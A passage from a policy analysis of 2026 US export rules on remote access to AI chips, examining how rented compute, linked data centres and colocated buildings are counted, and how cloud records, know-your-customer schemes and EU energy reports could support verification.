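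It is less obvious how the rule applies if the tenant runs a model on the chips and sells the outputs to Chinese companies, rather than renting out the chips. Those companies arguably get indirect access to computing power. But the same servers would also serve other customers, so someone would have to decide how to convert the Chinese companies' share of the outputs into a share of the chips.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems also makes verification harder. These programs choose what an online shop or social media feed shows each user, and the Bureau considers them less of a threat. They can run on the same H100s as a language model, and a customer can switch from one to the other without anyone touching the hardware. An official who finds a Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s therefore needs to know both who the company is and what it is running, but the cloud provider may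 not be able to see what is running.

### Adding up customers, hours and parts of chips

The Bureau's wording leaves unclear whether customers' computing power should be added together. Its detailed description of the control refers to computing power "to or for an entity", which suggests measuring each company separately, but elsewhere it refers to "companies", which suggests a total. If each company is measured separately, the cloud provider could rent 700 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese companies, or 14,000 chips, without a licence, whereas a total would require one as soon as the second company signed up. Under American law, the singular usually includes the plural unless the context suggests otherwise, which favours a total, as does the purpose of the rule. However, 20 small customers who don't cooperate are less worrying than one large customer if the concern is that a single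 company could train or run an advanced model.

The length of a rental is harder to account for, because the Bureau refers to a "volume" of computing but measures it in TPP, which is a rate. Renting 800 H100s for an hour exceeds the limit, while renting 700 for a year doesn't, even though the year's rental provides more than 7,000 times as much computing (about 6.1 million chip-hours, compared with 800). Any capacity threshold works this way, but it matters more for rented chips than for owned ones because a customer can rent 100 chips on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday. The Bureau could use the highest figure at any moment or an average over a month. A monthly average would let a covered company use several thousand chips for a few days each month without exceeding the limit.

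The word "access" is the best indication of whether reserved chips count when the customer leaves them idle. A customer with an exclusive reservation can use the chips at any time, so it has access to them even when it runs nothing. Counting reservations would also be simpler than measuring use, and it would stop a customer from keeping thousands of chips ready while reporting only those in use.

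Operators can also divide a chip between customers. An H100 can be split into as many as seven isolated parts, each rented separately. Passing the limit takes more than 5,300 of the smallest parts if each counts for its share of the chip's TPP, but only 758, which fit on 109 H100s, if each counts as a whole chip. Counting shares is much more sensible, but the Bureau's existing instructions for adding up TPP are written for whole chips. Counting is harder still when customers take turns on a whole chip, because each can briefly use its full speed.

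The Bureau could deal with much of this through a single definition. For instance, it could count the most TPP that covered companies were entitled to use at any one time, including reservations, and count part of a chip as the same proportion of that chip's TPP. It would still have to decide how to treat very short rentals.

### Linked data centres

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites on a common network that pool resources, spread work among themselves, keep copies of the same data and operate as one. The connection can be digital. When a covered company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined 12,665,600 TPP exceeds the limit and a licence is required.

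The 2023 executive order defined a cluster by the speed of its network and limited it to one data centre. The new test, as Morrison Foerster describes it, depends on what the network does, so it can cover sites in different cities. That makes it harder to avoid by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It may also link a very large number of sites, because cloud providers routinely copy customers' data between sites and move work from busy sites to quiet ones. A provider with 40 H100s at each of 20 sites might have to count them as one site with 800. However, if two sites must do everything in the description to count as linked, a provider might avoid having them counted together by not copying data between them.

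Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest. An operator could then show an official one small, separate group of servers, which would be easier than reconstructing who had used what across the whole network. The separation wouldn't reduce the amount of computing those companies receive.

The rule is weakest when a customer rents from several unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten cloud providers, for a total of 7,000 chips, while each provider stayed below the limit at 11,082,400 TPP. If the customer connected the chips with its own software, the facilities might count as linked, but none of the providers would know about the other nine. Slow connections between the facilities would make the chips much worse for training than a single cluster, though they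 could still run finished models well.

### Who has to know in a shared building?

This can happen even within one colocated building. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from a cloud provider in one suite and another 400 from a different provider in the next. If the building counts as a single data centre, it provides the company with more than 12,000,000 TPP. If each suite counts as its own data centre, neither reaches the limit unless the two are linked. The Bureau's summary uses "data center" for both the place where the chips go and the company that must vet its customers, which works only when one company runs the whole site.

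Even if the building counts as a single unit, neither chip owner would know that the limit had been passed, because competitors don't normally tell each other who their customers are. The Chinese company would know, but it isn't the one that needs the licence.

The landlord's position is unclear too. When a data centre's use changes, the Bureau says a licence is needed by "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". "Owner" could mean the landlord, who owns the building, or the company that owns the chips. The more natural reading is that the chip owner or the cloud provider makes the transfer, because they decide who can use the machines. The landlord usually doesn't know who those companies' customers are and couldn't cut off one customer's access without switching off the racks.

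A landlord might still learn enough to have knowledge in the legal sense. If a Chinese company ordered its own cable into the cloud provider's suite, the landlord would have the company's name on the order, and it would be hard to claim not to know who was using the suite. But the order wouldn't show whether the company had eight chips there or 8,000. A practical rule would require landlords to keep these orders and hand them over on request, and leave the threshold calculations to the companies that rent out the chips.

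### Data centres that already serve covered companies

A data centre that was already providing more than the limit to covered companies before 19 November 2026 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. It must have the licence by then, not just have applied, so meeting the deadline also depends on how quickly the Bureau works. The comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, so operators will probably have to decide how to count their customers before the Bureau has answered any questions about it.

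An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". The phrase doesn't make clear whether continuing without a licence is itself a violation or only makes it harder to buy more chips. An operator that plans to expand would take either seriously, but one that already has all the chips it needs might not worry much about limits on buying more.

Operators also have some reason to feel that the rules changed after they deployed their chips. In guidance earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide" data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations that they didn't have to stop using their chips. The new rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were legal. An operator applying for a licence would have to describe such a deployment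 to the agency that might penalise it, which could deter some operators from applying.

### The five countries

The same rule also introduced a licence requirement, separate from the 12,000,000 limit, for exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau thinks chips are more likely than usual to be diverted from these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others.

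The rule exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, provided the chips are reported. Morrison Foerster explains that the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. These are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, whereas data centres in the Bureau's approval programme report every six months. But a chip seller usually knows where it sent the chips and not who later rented them, so its reports will usually not identify the renters.

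If the example building were in Malaysia, an American cloud provider could bring in its 60,000 chips without a country licence as long as the seller filed its reports, but a Malaysian neighbour's 45,000 would need a licence. The remote-access control would apply to both suites, so the American provider would still need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

The exemption is harder to apply when the owner leases out its chips. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If the Malaysian company bought chips and leased all of them to an American company for several years, the tenant might be the end user, and the owner might then not need a licence. Officials would have to read the lease to find out, and would need some way to learn when it ended.

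### Can the Bureau enforce it?

Supporters of the rule have concentrated on the loophole it closes. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, who called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". The principle is hard to dispute if you accept the chip controls, since stopping a company from buying 20,000 H100s achieves little if it can rent the same chips instead. But Moolenaar's statement doesn't address how anyone would find out who is renting them.

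The doubts so far are mostly practical. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises concerns about the Bureau's capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of complying with it. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies that would have to comply, tells them to review their customer checks and contracts now and to consider taking their concerns to the Bureau. The rule's authorship may add to the difficulty, because the Bureau's staff will have to answer detailed questions about how to count chips under a text that other people drafted. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had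 never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau hadn't written.

The Bureau's threat is strong because it can cut off the supply of American chips, which most operators of large AI data centres want to keep buying. It also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing for the whole country. A government that might lose its chip supply has a reason to inspect data centres that American officials can't easily enter.

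This should work fairly well against large, dedicated deployments. If a Chinese company takes all 20,000 of the tenant's H100s, it has 26 times the limit, so disputes about how to count hours or parts of chips don't matter. The contract would be large, and the chip seller and the provider's lenders would probably ask who the customer was. Many people would have to cooperate to keep the deal secret.

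Small deployments are harder to check. A provider with 60,000 chips and hundreds of customers could exceed the limit by accident if several customers turned out to have the same Chinese parent or a reseller signed up a new client. To detect this, an official would need to know who each customer was, who owned it and how many chips it could use at any moment. The licence application and serial numbers don't contain that information, so the official would have to get it from the provider.

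## Cloud records as evidence of who used how much

A cloud provider has to know which account rented which chips, and for how long, to bill correctly. It therefore already holds much of the evidence an official would need to work out how much computing a customer had.

The provider's records for the tenant in the example building would list the account, the company that opened it, the type and number of chips (20,000 H100s), their place on the network, the start and end of the rental, and the hours charged. The usual unit is the chip-hour, or one chip for one hour, so renting 20,000 chips for 60 days comes to 28.8 million chip-hours.

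Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what data they collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
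| Activity inside each server and chip | Some providers do | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| The customer's code and data | No | Does not apply |

The provider's evidence of how much a customer used is therefore better than its evidence of who the customer is.

Cloud bills do not always show how much computing a customer used. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, so those bills follow actual use fairly closely. But they charge for reserved machines by the day or the month, and a reservation costs the same whether or not the customer runs anything. None of the major providers publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices computing, so an official would have to learn each company's system before comparing their figures.

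Cloud providers have no standard period for keeping records. According to Heim and colleagues, they keep them for as long as the law or their own business requires, and the period varies with the kind of data. They probably keep invoices longest, because accountants and tax authorities need them. They have less reason to keep minute-by-minute power readings, so an official who asked about a job from two years ago might get only the invoice.

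Ordinary audits of these records check less than a compute threshold requires. A financial auditor might trace a sample of invoices to the matching contracts, usage logs and payments. This could show that the provider had overcharged a customer or invented a sale, but not whether the chips were busy or what they were doing. An audit of customer checks examines whether the company collected the right documents and compared the names with government blacklists. Avellar and Grunewald propose such audits for chip exporters, partly to catch companies that avoid learning inconvenient facts about their customers. They point out that the exporter would still have to flag which customers had passed the reporting threshold, and that an exporter wanting to avoid scrutiny could leave some out.

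### An idea from banking

Banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. In 2023 Microsoft called for similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks on users of powerful AI computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how these checks might work.

Their scheme would apply to customers whose computing passed a set total of operations. Because providers bill by the chip-hour, they could estimate the total without looking at customers' code or data. They would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks. Those checks would cover the company's directors and owners, the purpose of the rental and anyone subletting the chips from the customer. Providers would report customers that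 matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

Egan and Heim expected this to affect few companies, since most customers use far less computing than the largest AI developers. It would also be hard to rent that much without attracting attention. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security that December, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider. At their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the tenant's 60 days would cost $144 million. The provider's sales staff would certainly know about a deal of that size, but they might not know who ultimately controlled the customer.

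The history of banking also suggests how compute reporting could go wrong. American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion. Customers split large cash transactions into smaller ones to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. A cloud customer can likewise split up its chip-hours to stay below a compute threshold.

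### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The US government proposed customer checks by cloud providers in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024). The proposal was mainly aimed at hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones when noticed. It therefore set no minimum size and covered American companies that rent out almost any kind of computing, including virtual machines and whole servers.

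Each provider would have collected every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who own at least 25% of a customer or have substantial control over it. If the tenant in the example was an American company with American owners, the provider could have accepted the tenant's details without checking them.

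A separate part of the proposal would have required providers to report any deal they knew "could allow" a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Bureau would have set the technical conditions later. The executive order behind this part set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

The report would have contained the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. The Bureau asked for comments on what else to include, but the proposal didn't require the number of chips, the hours or the estimated operations. An official would have learned that the provider thought a run was large enough to report, but wouldn't have had the figures needed to check whether it was.

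The record-keeping rule had a similar gap. It would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, but not usage logs. An official could have identified a tenant without knowing how much compute it had used.

The proposal was stronger on resale. It treated American resellers as providers, with the same duties. A foreign reseller needed an identity programme that met the same standard, and the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it received evidence that the reseller had no such programme or wasn't following it. However, the Bureau didn't count an American provider's foreign subsidiary as an American provider, so a company could have kept some customers outside the rule by serving them through such a subsidiary.

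The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024. The AI reports were based on the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based mainly on a January 2021 order that the revocation didn't cover, so the Bureau could still have gone ahead with them. It doesn't appear to have done so. In February 2026 an online tracker of Federal Register documents listed no final rule for the proposal, though such a tracker can miss things.

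### Turning chip-hours into operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has consumed. Avellar and Grunewald build on their work and use the same formula as the European Commission:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Suppose the tenant trains at 16 bits for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, and achieves 40% of the chips' dense peak:

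20,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 5,184,000 = 4.1 × 10^25

The provider knows three of these numbers fairly well but may have to guess the utilisation. The table shows how much that guess matters and what each provider would see if the tenant split the same work evenly across five providers.

| Utilisation | Total operations | At each of five providers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
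| 40% | 4.1 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 1.03 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Only the last row is a limit that the provider can state without seeing the job. That limit is slightly above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so the provider can't rule out from chip-hours alone that the tenant passed the threshold. But passing it in 16-bit arithmetic would take a utilisation above 97%, which no real training run achieves. The exact utilisation hardly matters for the EU threshold of 10^25, because the tenant would pass it at anything above 10%.

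The provider may not know the number format either. A job that ran entirely at 8 bits, where the H100 is twice as fast, would pass 10^26 operations at about 49% utilisation. A provider that wanted a safe upper limit would therefore have to report 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

Even specialists can get different answers from this formula. Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, which is consistent with the H100's dense 16-bit peak. Heim and colleagues estimated around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but using the same peak, about 38,000 would be enough for that duration and utilisation. A regulator could avoid such discrepancies by publishing a peak for each chip and a default utilisation.

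Providers can also measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, though reading the counters may require the manufacturer's software and access to the server. Power use is easier to measure, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate the measurement for each type of chip.

Better measurements wouldn't show how much of the computing went into one model. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as training it, because developers try things out and start again. If so, the tenant's 4.1 × 10^25 operations could have produced a model trained with 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The low end of that range is only just above the EU threshold.

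The provider might be able to tell training from other work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and sends a lot of data between them but little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that real customers' jobs vary more than the test jobs, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

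### A provisioning audit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald turn the formula into what they call a compute provisioning audit, which has four steps:

1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds measurements of utilisation or power if it has them.
2. It calculates the operations for each customer. If it can't measure utilisation, it uses the billed chip-hours and a default percentage, or makes an estimate from the power use.
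3. It adds up all of each customer's jobs and checks the result against the total chip-hours billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals for each customer to the Bureau or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

The third step is the main safeguard against mistakes. Suppose the logs show that the tenant ran three jobs of 12 million, 9 million and 6 million chip-hours, a total of 27 million, but the provider billed for 28.8 million. The other 1.8 million may be time when chips were idle or broken, or a job that someone left out. The provider would have to explain the difference.

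The provider carries out all four steps itself, so the method is closer to self-reporting than to an independent audit. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting it to customers that use more than a certain number of chip-hours per quarter.

They had in mind a possible limit on the total operations that foreign providers could sell to some customers. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP that the Bureau introduced in November 2026 is a rate, so a half-yearly total can't show whether a customer exceeded it. The tenant's 28.8 million chip-hours could mean 20,000 chips for 60 days or about 6,600 chips for the whole half-year. The allocation logs show how many chips each customer was able to use at one time, so a provider could also report the largest number.

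An outside auditor could make the method much stronger by accounting for every chip instead of only the customers on the provider's list. From January to June, the cloud provider's 60,000 H100s have about 261 million chip-hours available. For each of those hours, the chip must have been in use by a customer, in use for the provider's own projects, idle, or out of service. If the provider left the tenant out, it would have to explain 28.8 million chip-hours, or 11% of the total, some other way. It could claim that the chips were idle, but the landlord's power readings would probably contradict that. This test relies on an accurate count of the chips, so it works best together with inspections.

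### Matching hours to customers

Idle chips cause the simplest errors. If the tenant reserves 20,000 H100s for 60 days but uses them for only 30, a provider that applies a 40% default to the billed hours reports twice the true number of operations. The formula uses active time, so the provider needs a usage log or power readings as well as the bill.

Virtual machines make the records harder to read. A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer, and a provider can run several on one server. If seven customers each rent a seventh of an H100 for an hour, a log that lists the whole chip under each name will show seven chip-hours instead of one. As with the November 2026 limit, counting fractions of a chip avoids the error. Heim and Egan note that customers don't usually share an AI chip, so the error mostly affects small customers.

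With bare-metal rental, the customer rents a whole server and controls all its software. The provider still runs the network and knows which server it rented out and for how long. But it can't easily read the counters inside the chips, so it may have to estimate compute from power use and network traffic, or report only the maximum the server could have done in that time. Large AI developers are the most likely to want whole servers, so the provider may have the least detail about the jobs most likely to reach the reporting threshold.

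A customer can also hold several accounts. If the tenant rented 4,000 chips through each of five subsidiaries, a report sorted by account would show five medium-sized customers. Egan and Heim would make the provider responsible for spotting this. They think providers probably already look for it, to stop customers from getting round their terms of service. Checking who owns each subsidiary would catch simple cases, but it would work less well against shell companies with different nominal owners, especially since AI can now produce convincing false documents.

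### The same chips in two reports

Resale can hide the real user and also make the total too high. Suppose the tenant rents 5,000 of its 20,000 H100s to a start-up for the full 60 days. The tenant is now both a customer and a provider, and both companies file honest reports.

| Company reporting | Customer named | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Tenant | 28.8 million |
| Tenant | Start-up | 7.2 million |
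| Sum of the reports | | 36.0 million |
| Chip-hours that really existed | | 28.8 million |

An official who added up the reports would count the start-up's 7.2 million chip-hours twice. The tenant's total would also be too high, because the tenant kept only 21.6 million chip-hours for itself. At 40% utilisation, the start-up's share is 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just enough to pass the EU threshold if it all went into one model.

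It would be safer for the cloud provider to keep reporting the full amount and mark the part it knows its customer has resold than to subtract that part. If the provider subtracted the 5,000 chips and the tenant was a foreign company with no duty to report, nobody would report them. In its own report, the reseller would name its supplier and list the servers involved, so that an official could match the two reports and count each chip once. A second resale, by the start-up to someone else, would need another matching report.

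The 2024 proposal would have produced duplicate reports of training runs because it treated American resellers as providers. Duplicates do little harm if an official can tell that they describe the same run. The proposed report contents might not have made that possible, since the provider would have named the tenant and the tenant would have named the start-up.

### Adding up across several providers

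As with the November 2026 rule, one provider's records can't show what a customer rents elsewhere. If the tenant split its 4.1 × 10^25 operations evenly among five providers, each could truthfully report a customer below the EU threshold, even though the total is about four times that threshold.

A customer could split a training run among several providers in two ways. It could rent 4,000 chips from each provider for 60 days and connect them, which would slow the work down. Or it could rent 20,000 chips from one provider for 12 days, then copy the half-trained model to the next and carry on there. The second way needs no fast link between data centres, and the total computing at each provider is the same. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, so that a customer using 20,000 chips stands out even if it leaves after 12 days.

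Heim and colleagues think splitting a training run across providers would often be impractical. They argue that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above today's models. They add that few companies can supply enough chips. This is persuasive for a run ten times the size of the threshold, but a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations between two providers and stay under the American threshold at each.

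Catching this requires combining the providers' records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform where providers would share information about customers, much as banks do to detect fraud.

The case against sharing is fairly strong because chip-hours can be a trade secret, even though they don't reveal a customer's code or data. A competitor who learned that the tenant had used 28.8 million chip-hours in two months could guess that a large new model was on the way. Several of the biggest cloud companies also develop AI models or have close ties to companies that do, so the competitor might be one of the providers on the platform.

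Competition law is another obstacle, because it may restrict what rival companies can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The comparison isn't very close, because information on cyber threats is less useful to a rival than a list of its competitors' largest customers. Egan and Heim also suggest that the agencies publish guidance on sharing customer records, or that Congress protect such sharing by law. Either would give providers more certainty.

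Private set intersection could reduce how much the providers reveal. It lets two companies find which names appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. The providers could use it to look for customers that were close to the threshold with one of them and also renting a lot from another. But it finds only matching names, so it would miss a customer that used a different shell company with each provider.

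It would be simpler for the providers to report only to the government. Heim and Egan suggest this for half-yearly figures on how much computing goes to each region, partly because of competition law, and it would also work for reports on individual customers. The Bureau could add up the five reports of 8.2 × 10^24 operations without the providers learning anything about each other.

Reporting to the government protects customers' privacy less, particularly for customers abroad. Heim and colleagues point out that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. They suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. The ally would probably accept this more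 easily, but the Bureau would have to wait for another government before it could finish its calculations.

The government would also have to ask for reports on customers well below the threshold. A run of 10^26 operations split evenly across five providers reaches only 20% of the threshold at each, too little to set off the warnings at 50% and 80% that Egan and Heim propose. If providers reported every customer above 10%, the Bureau could detect an even split across as many as ten of them, but it would also collect the records of many companies that never came near the threshold.

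## The European Union's energy reports from colocated data centres

The European Union already collects yearly figures from data centres with many tenants, for energy policy rather than AI. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires owners and operators of data centres to publish information such as floor area, power, and energy and water use, and to send more detailed figures to a European database. The scheme is a useful precedent because it makes landlords responsible for reporting, whereas American compute rules have mostly left them out.

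The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of "installed information technology power demand", which is the sum of the power ratings of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. This sum excludes cooling and, like peak throughput, doesn't depend on how heavily the equipment is used.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a consultants' study of the first round of reports, notes that the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection and that Germany sets a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts.

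### Who reports for a shared building

The regulation has three types of data centre.

| Type | Who runs the servers | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | The company that runs the building, for its own needs | That company |
| Colocation | Customers, who install their own | The landlord |
| Co-hosting | The building's operator, which gives customers access to them | The operator |

The example building is a colocation data centre, and the cloud provider and its neighbour are the landlord's customers. The cloud provider is not a co-hosting operator, even though it gives the tenant access to servers, because it does not run the building. The landlord would therefore file one report covering all 105,000 H100s and nobody else would file, which avoids double counting.

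The EU energy report names only the data centre's owner and operator. It has no field for customers' names or the number of chips. The tenant also isn't the landlord's customer.

A data centre can be one structure or a group of structures, but each data centre on a campus needs its own report. The regulation gives no test for distinguishing a group of structures from a campus of several data centres. This makes little difference to energy statistics, because the totals are the same unless splitting a site puts part of it below the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. The distinction would matter much more for a limit on clusters, and the EU's definition does not take into account the network between buildings.

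### Figures that only tenants have

A colocation operator can measure electricity on its own. Under the regulation, it normally measures the energy going to computers at their uninterruptible power supplies (backup power systems). But it also has to report the capacity of its customers' servers and storage.

Even installed power can be hard to report, because the landlord may not know the rating of every customer's machines. In that case, the landlord can report the largest computing load that the building's power and cooling can support, as long as it indicates which figure it used. In a half-empty building, this maximum load could be twice the installed power.

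If installed power changes during the year, the landlord reports a weighted average. If the cloud provider's 60,000 H100s arrived in an existing building on 1 December, an average weighted by time would include only about a twelfth of their power. Checking a capacity threshold would instead require the highest installed power during the year.

Operators calculate server capacity by adding up performance scores based on SERT, a standard benchmark. In the first two rounds, colocation operators that couldn't gather enough data could report what they had and estimate how much of the floor area it covered. The duty applies only to new equipment. According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), operators didn't have to report any server capacity in 2024, and in 2025 they had to include only equipment installed after 6 June 2024. A hall full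 of H100s installed in 2023 could therefore have been missing from the server figures in both rounds.

Colocation operators may collect their customers' figures through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". Anonymity might make customers more willing to answer, but an official couldn't tell which customer supplied which figure.

Many landlords had trouble getting their tenants' data. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises and certifies data centres, found that the duty to collect it "has proved to be unworkable". It reported that one frustrated operator was considering sending its tenants a general letter asking for their data, while hoping that no one would respond. Even if tenants had responded, their answers might not have been comparable, because the industry had no agreed way of calculating server capacity.

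They would have been even less useful for AI chips. The consultants' assessment for the European Commission warned that the server metric might not capture the performance of servers built around GPUs such as the H100. Uptime Institute wanted operators to report those servers separately from ordinary ones.

### How many data centres reported

The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. By 20 June 2025 the consultants had data on 770 of the estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU.

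| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Without Germany, the share for the EU falls to 25%. Neither figure is a true compliance rate, because the estimated totals came largely from a commercial directory that data centres join voluntarily, and they include sites too small to have to report. Of the 770 data centres that reported, only 608 gave a capacity above 500 kilowatts.

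No country could tell the consultants how many data centres it had. This is a basic problem for any reporting duty, because officials can't ask a company for a missing report if they don't know its data centre exists. A regulator of AI clusters could start by getting a list of large grid connections from the electricity companies.

Operators filled in the main energy fields fairly well. About 94% gave a usable figure for installed power and 96% for the energy their IT equipment used. But 27% gave no usable figure for the temperature of waste heat, and 22% gave none for the energy from backup generators.

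A filled-in field could still be wrong. One of the consultants' tests checked "full load hours", roughly the year's energy divided by the installed power. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result is impossible. They flagged 183 data centres on this test, typically for results above 8,760 or below 50. Another 80 flags were for power per square metre, mostly because the figure was zero or implausibly low. The consultants judged 76.8% of data centres reliable overall and counted 151 as potentially unreliable, an oddly low count given that they had flagged 183 on the full-load-hours test alone.

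The averages look wrong too. Average installed power was 17,075 kilowatts, but the median was 1,287. Running at full power, equipment with the average rating would use the average annual IT energy in about 38 days. A few operators may have used the wrong unit, which the consultants list as a possible cause of errors. An operator that entered watts in a field for kilowatts would report a 600-kilowatt data centre as a 600-megawatt one, big enough for about 470,000 H100s.

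Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centres that reported. The consultants gave data ownership as one reason why other data centres didn't report. Customers often control the data about their own servers, and their contracts may forbid the colocation operator to share it without consent. Some colocation operators also had no combined figures for buildings with many customers. The consultants recommended different reporting requirements for each type of data centre, which seems right, since an enterprise operator can look up figures that a colocation operator has to request from customers.

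The second round doesn't seem to have gone much better, at least in the Netherlands. Operators there reported on 104 data centres, 24 more than the year before, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Estimates of the total number of Dutch data centres ranged from 184 to 289, so between 36% and 57% reported. Of those, 27% left out their energy use, and they had 48% of the reported floor space. The data centres that left it out were therefore larger than average, which is a serious problem for a threshold meant to catch large sites.

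### Checks and confidentiality

The regulation doesn't require anyone to audit the figures or visit the site. Operators must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years, so an inspector could trace a number back to its source. When the consultants looked, the European database had no automatic checks, though the Commission planned to add some. Some national systems rejected impossible values, and experts reviewed unusual ones. Some countries could also penalise operators that didn't report.

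Under the regulation, the European Commission can see every report and each government can see those from its own country, but they must keep the figures for individual data centres secret. The public database gives only national and EU totals and averages. Where it breaks the averages down by type or size of data centre, each category must contain at least three centres.

Even so, the second round of reporting was "compromised by concerns over confidentiality", according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Operators of AI clusters would probably worry more, because power use shows how fast their clusters are growing.

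Secrecy also made the reports harder to check. The consultants received anonymous data with no location more precise than the country, so they couldn't compare a declared figure with other information about the building. Officials enforcing a compute threshold would need names and addresses, even if the public never saw them.

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a revision, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it before it could take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the scheme each data centre would get a public label, with the first labels due in 2027.

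Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes two changes that would also help verify compute. Operators would have to measure IT energy at each rack. A rack in a colocated building usually belongs to one customer, so the operator could add up each customer's use, though it would report only the building's total. The Commission would also have to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider requiring certification or audits for some of the reported data. Even if it does require them, the scheme will have run for more than four years without audits.

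### From megawatts to H100s

Electricity is the best evidence a landlord has, because a customer can't easily run thousands of chips without the landlord's meters registering it. A rough conversion from power to chips is:

number of H100s = IT power × share used by H100 servers ÷ power per H100

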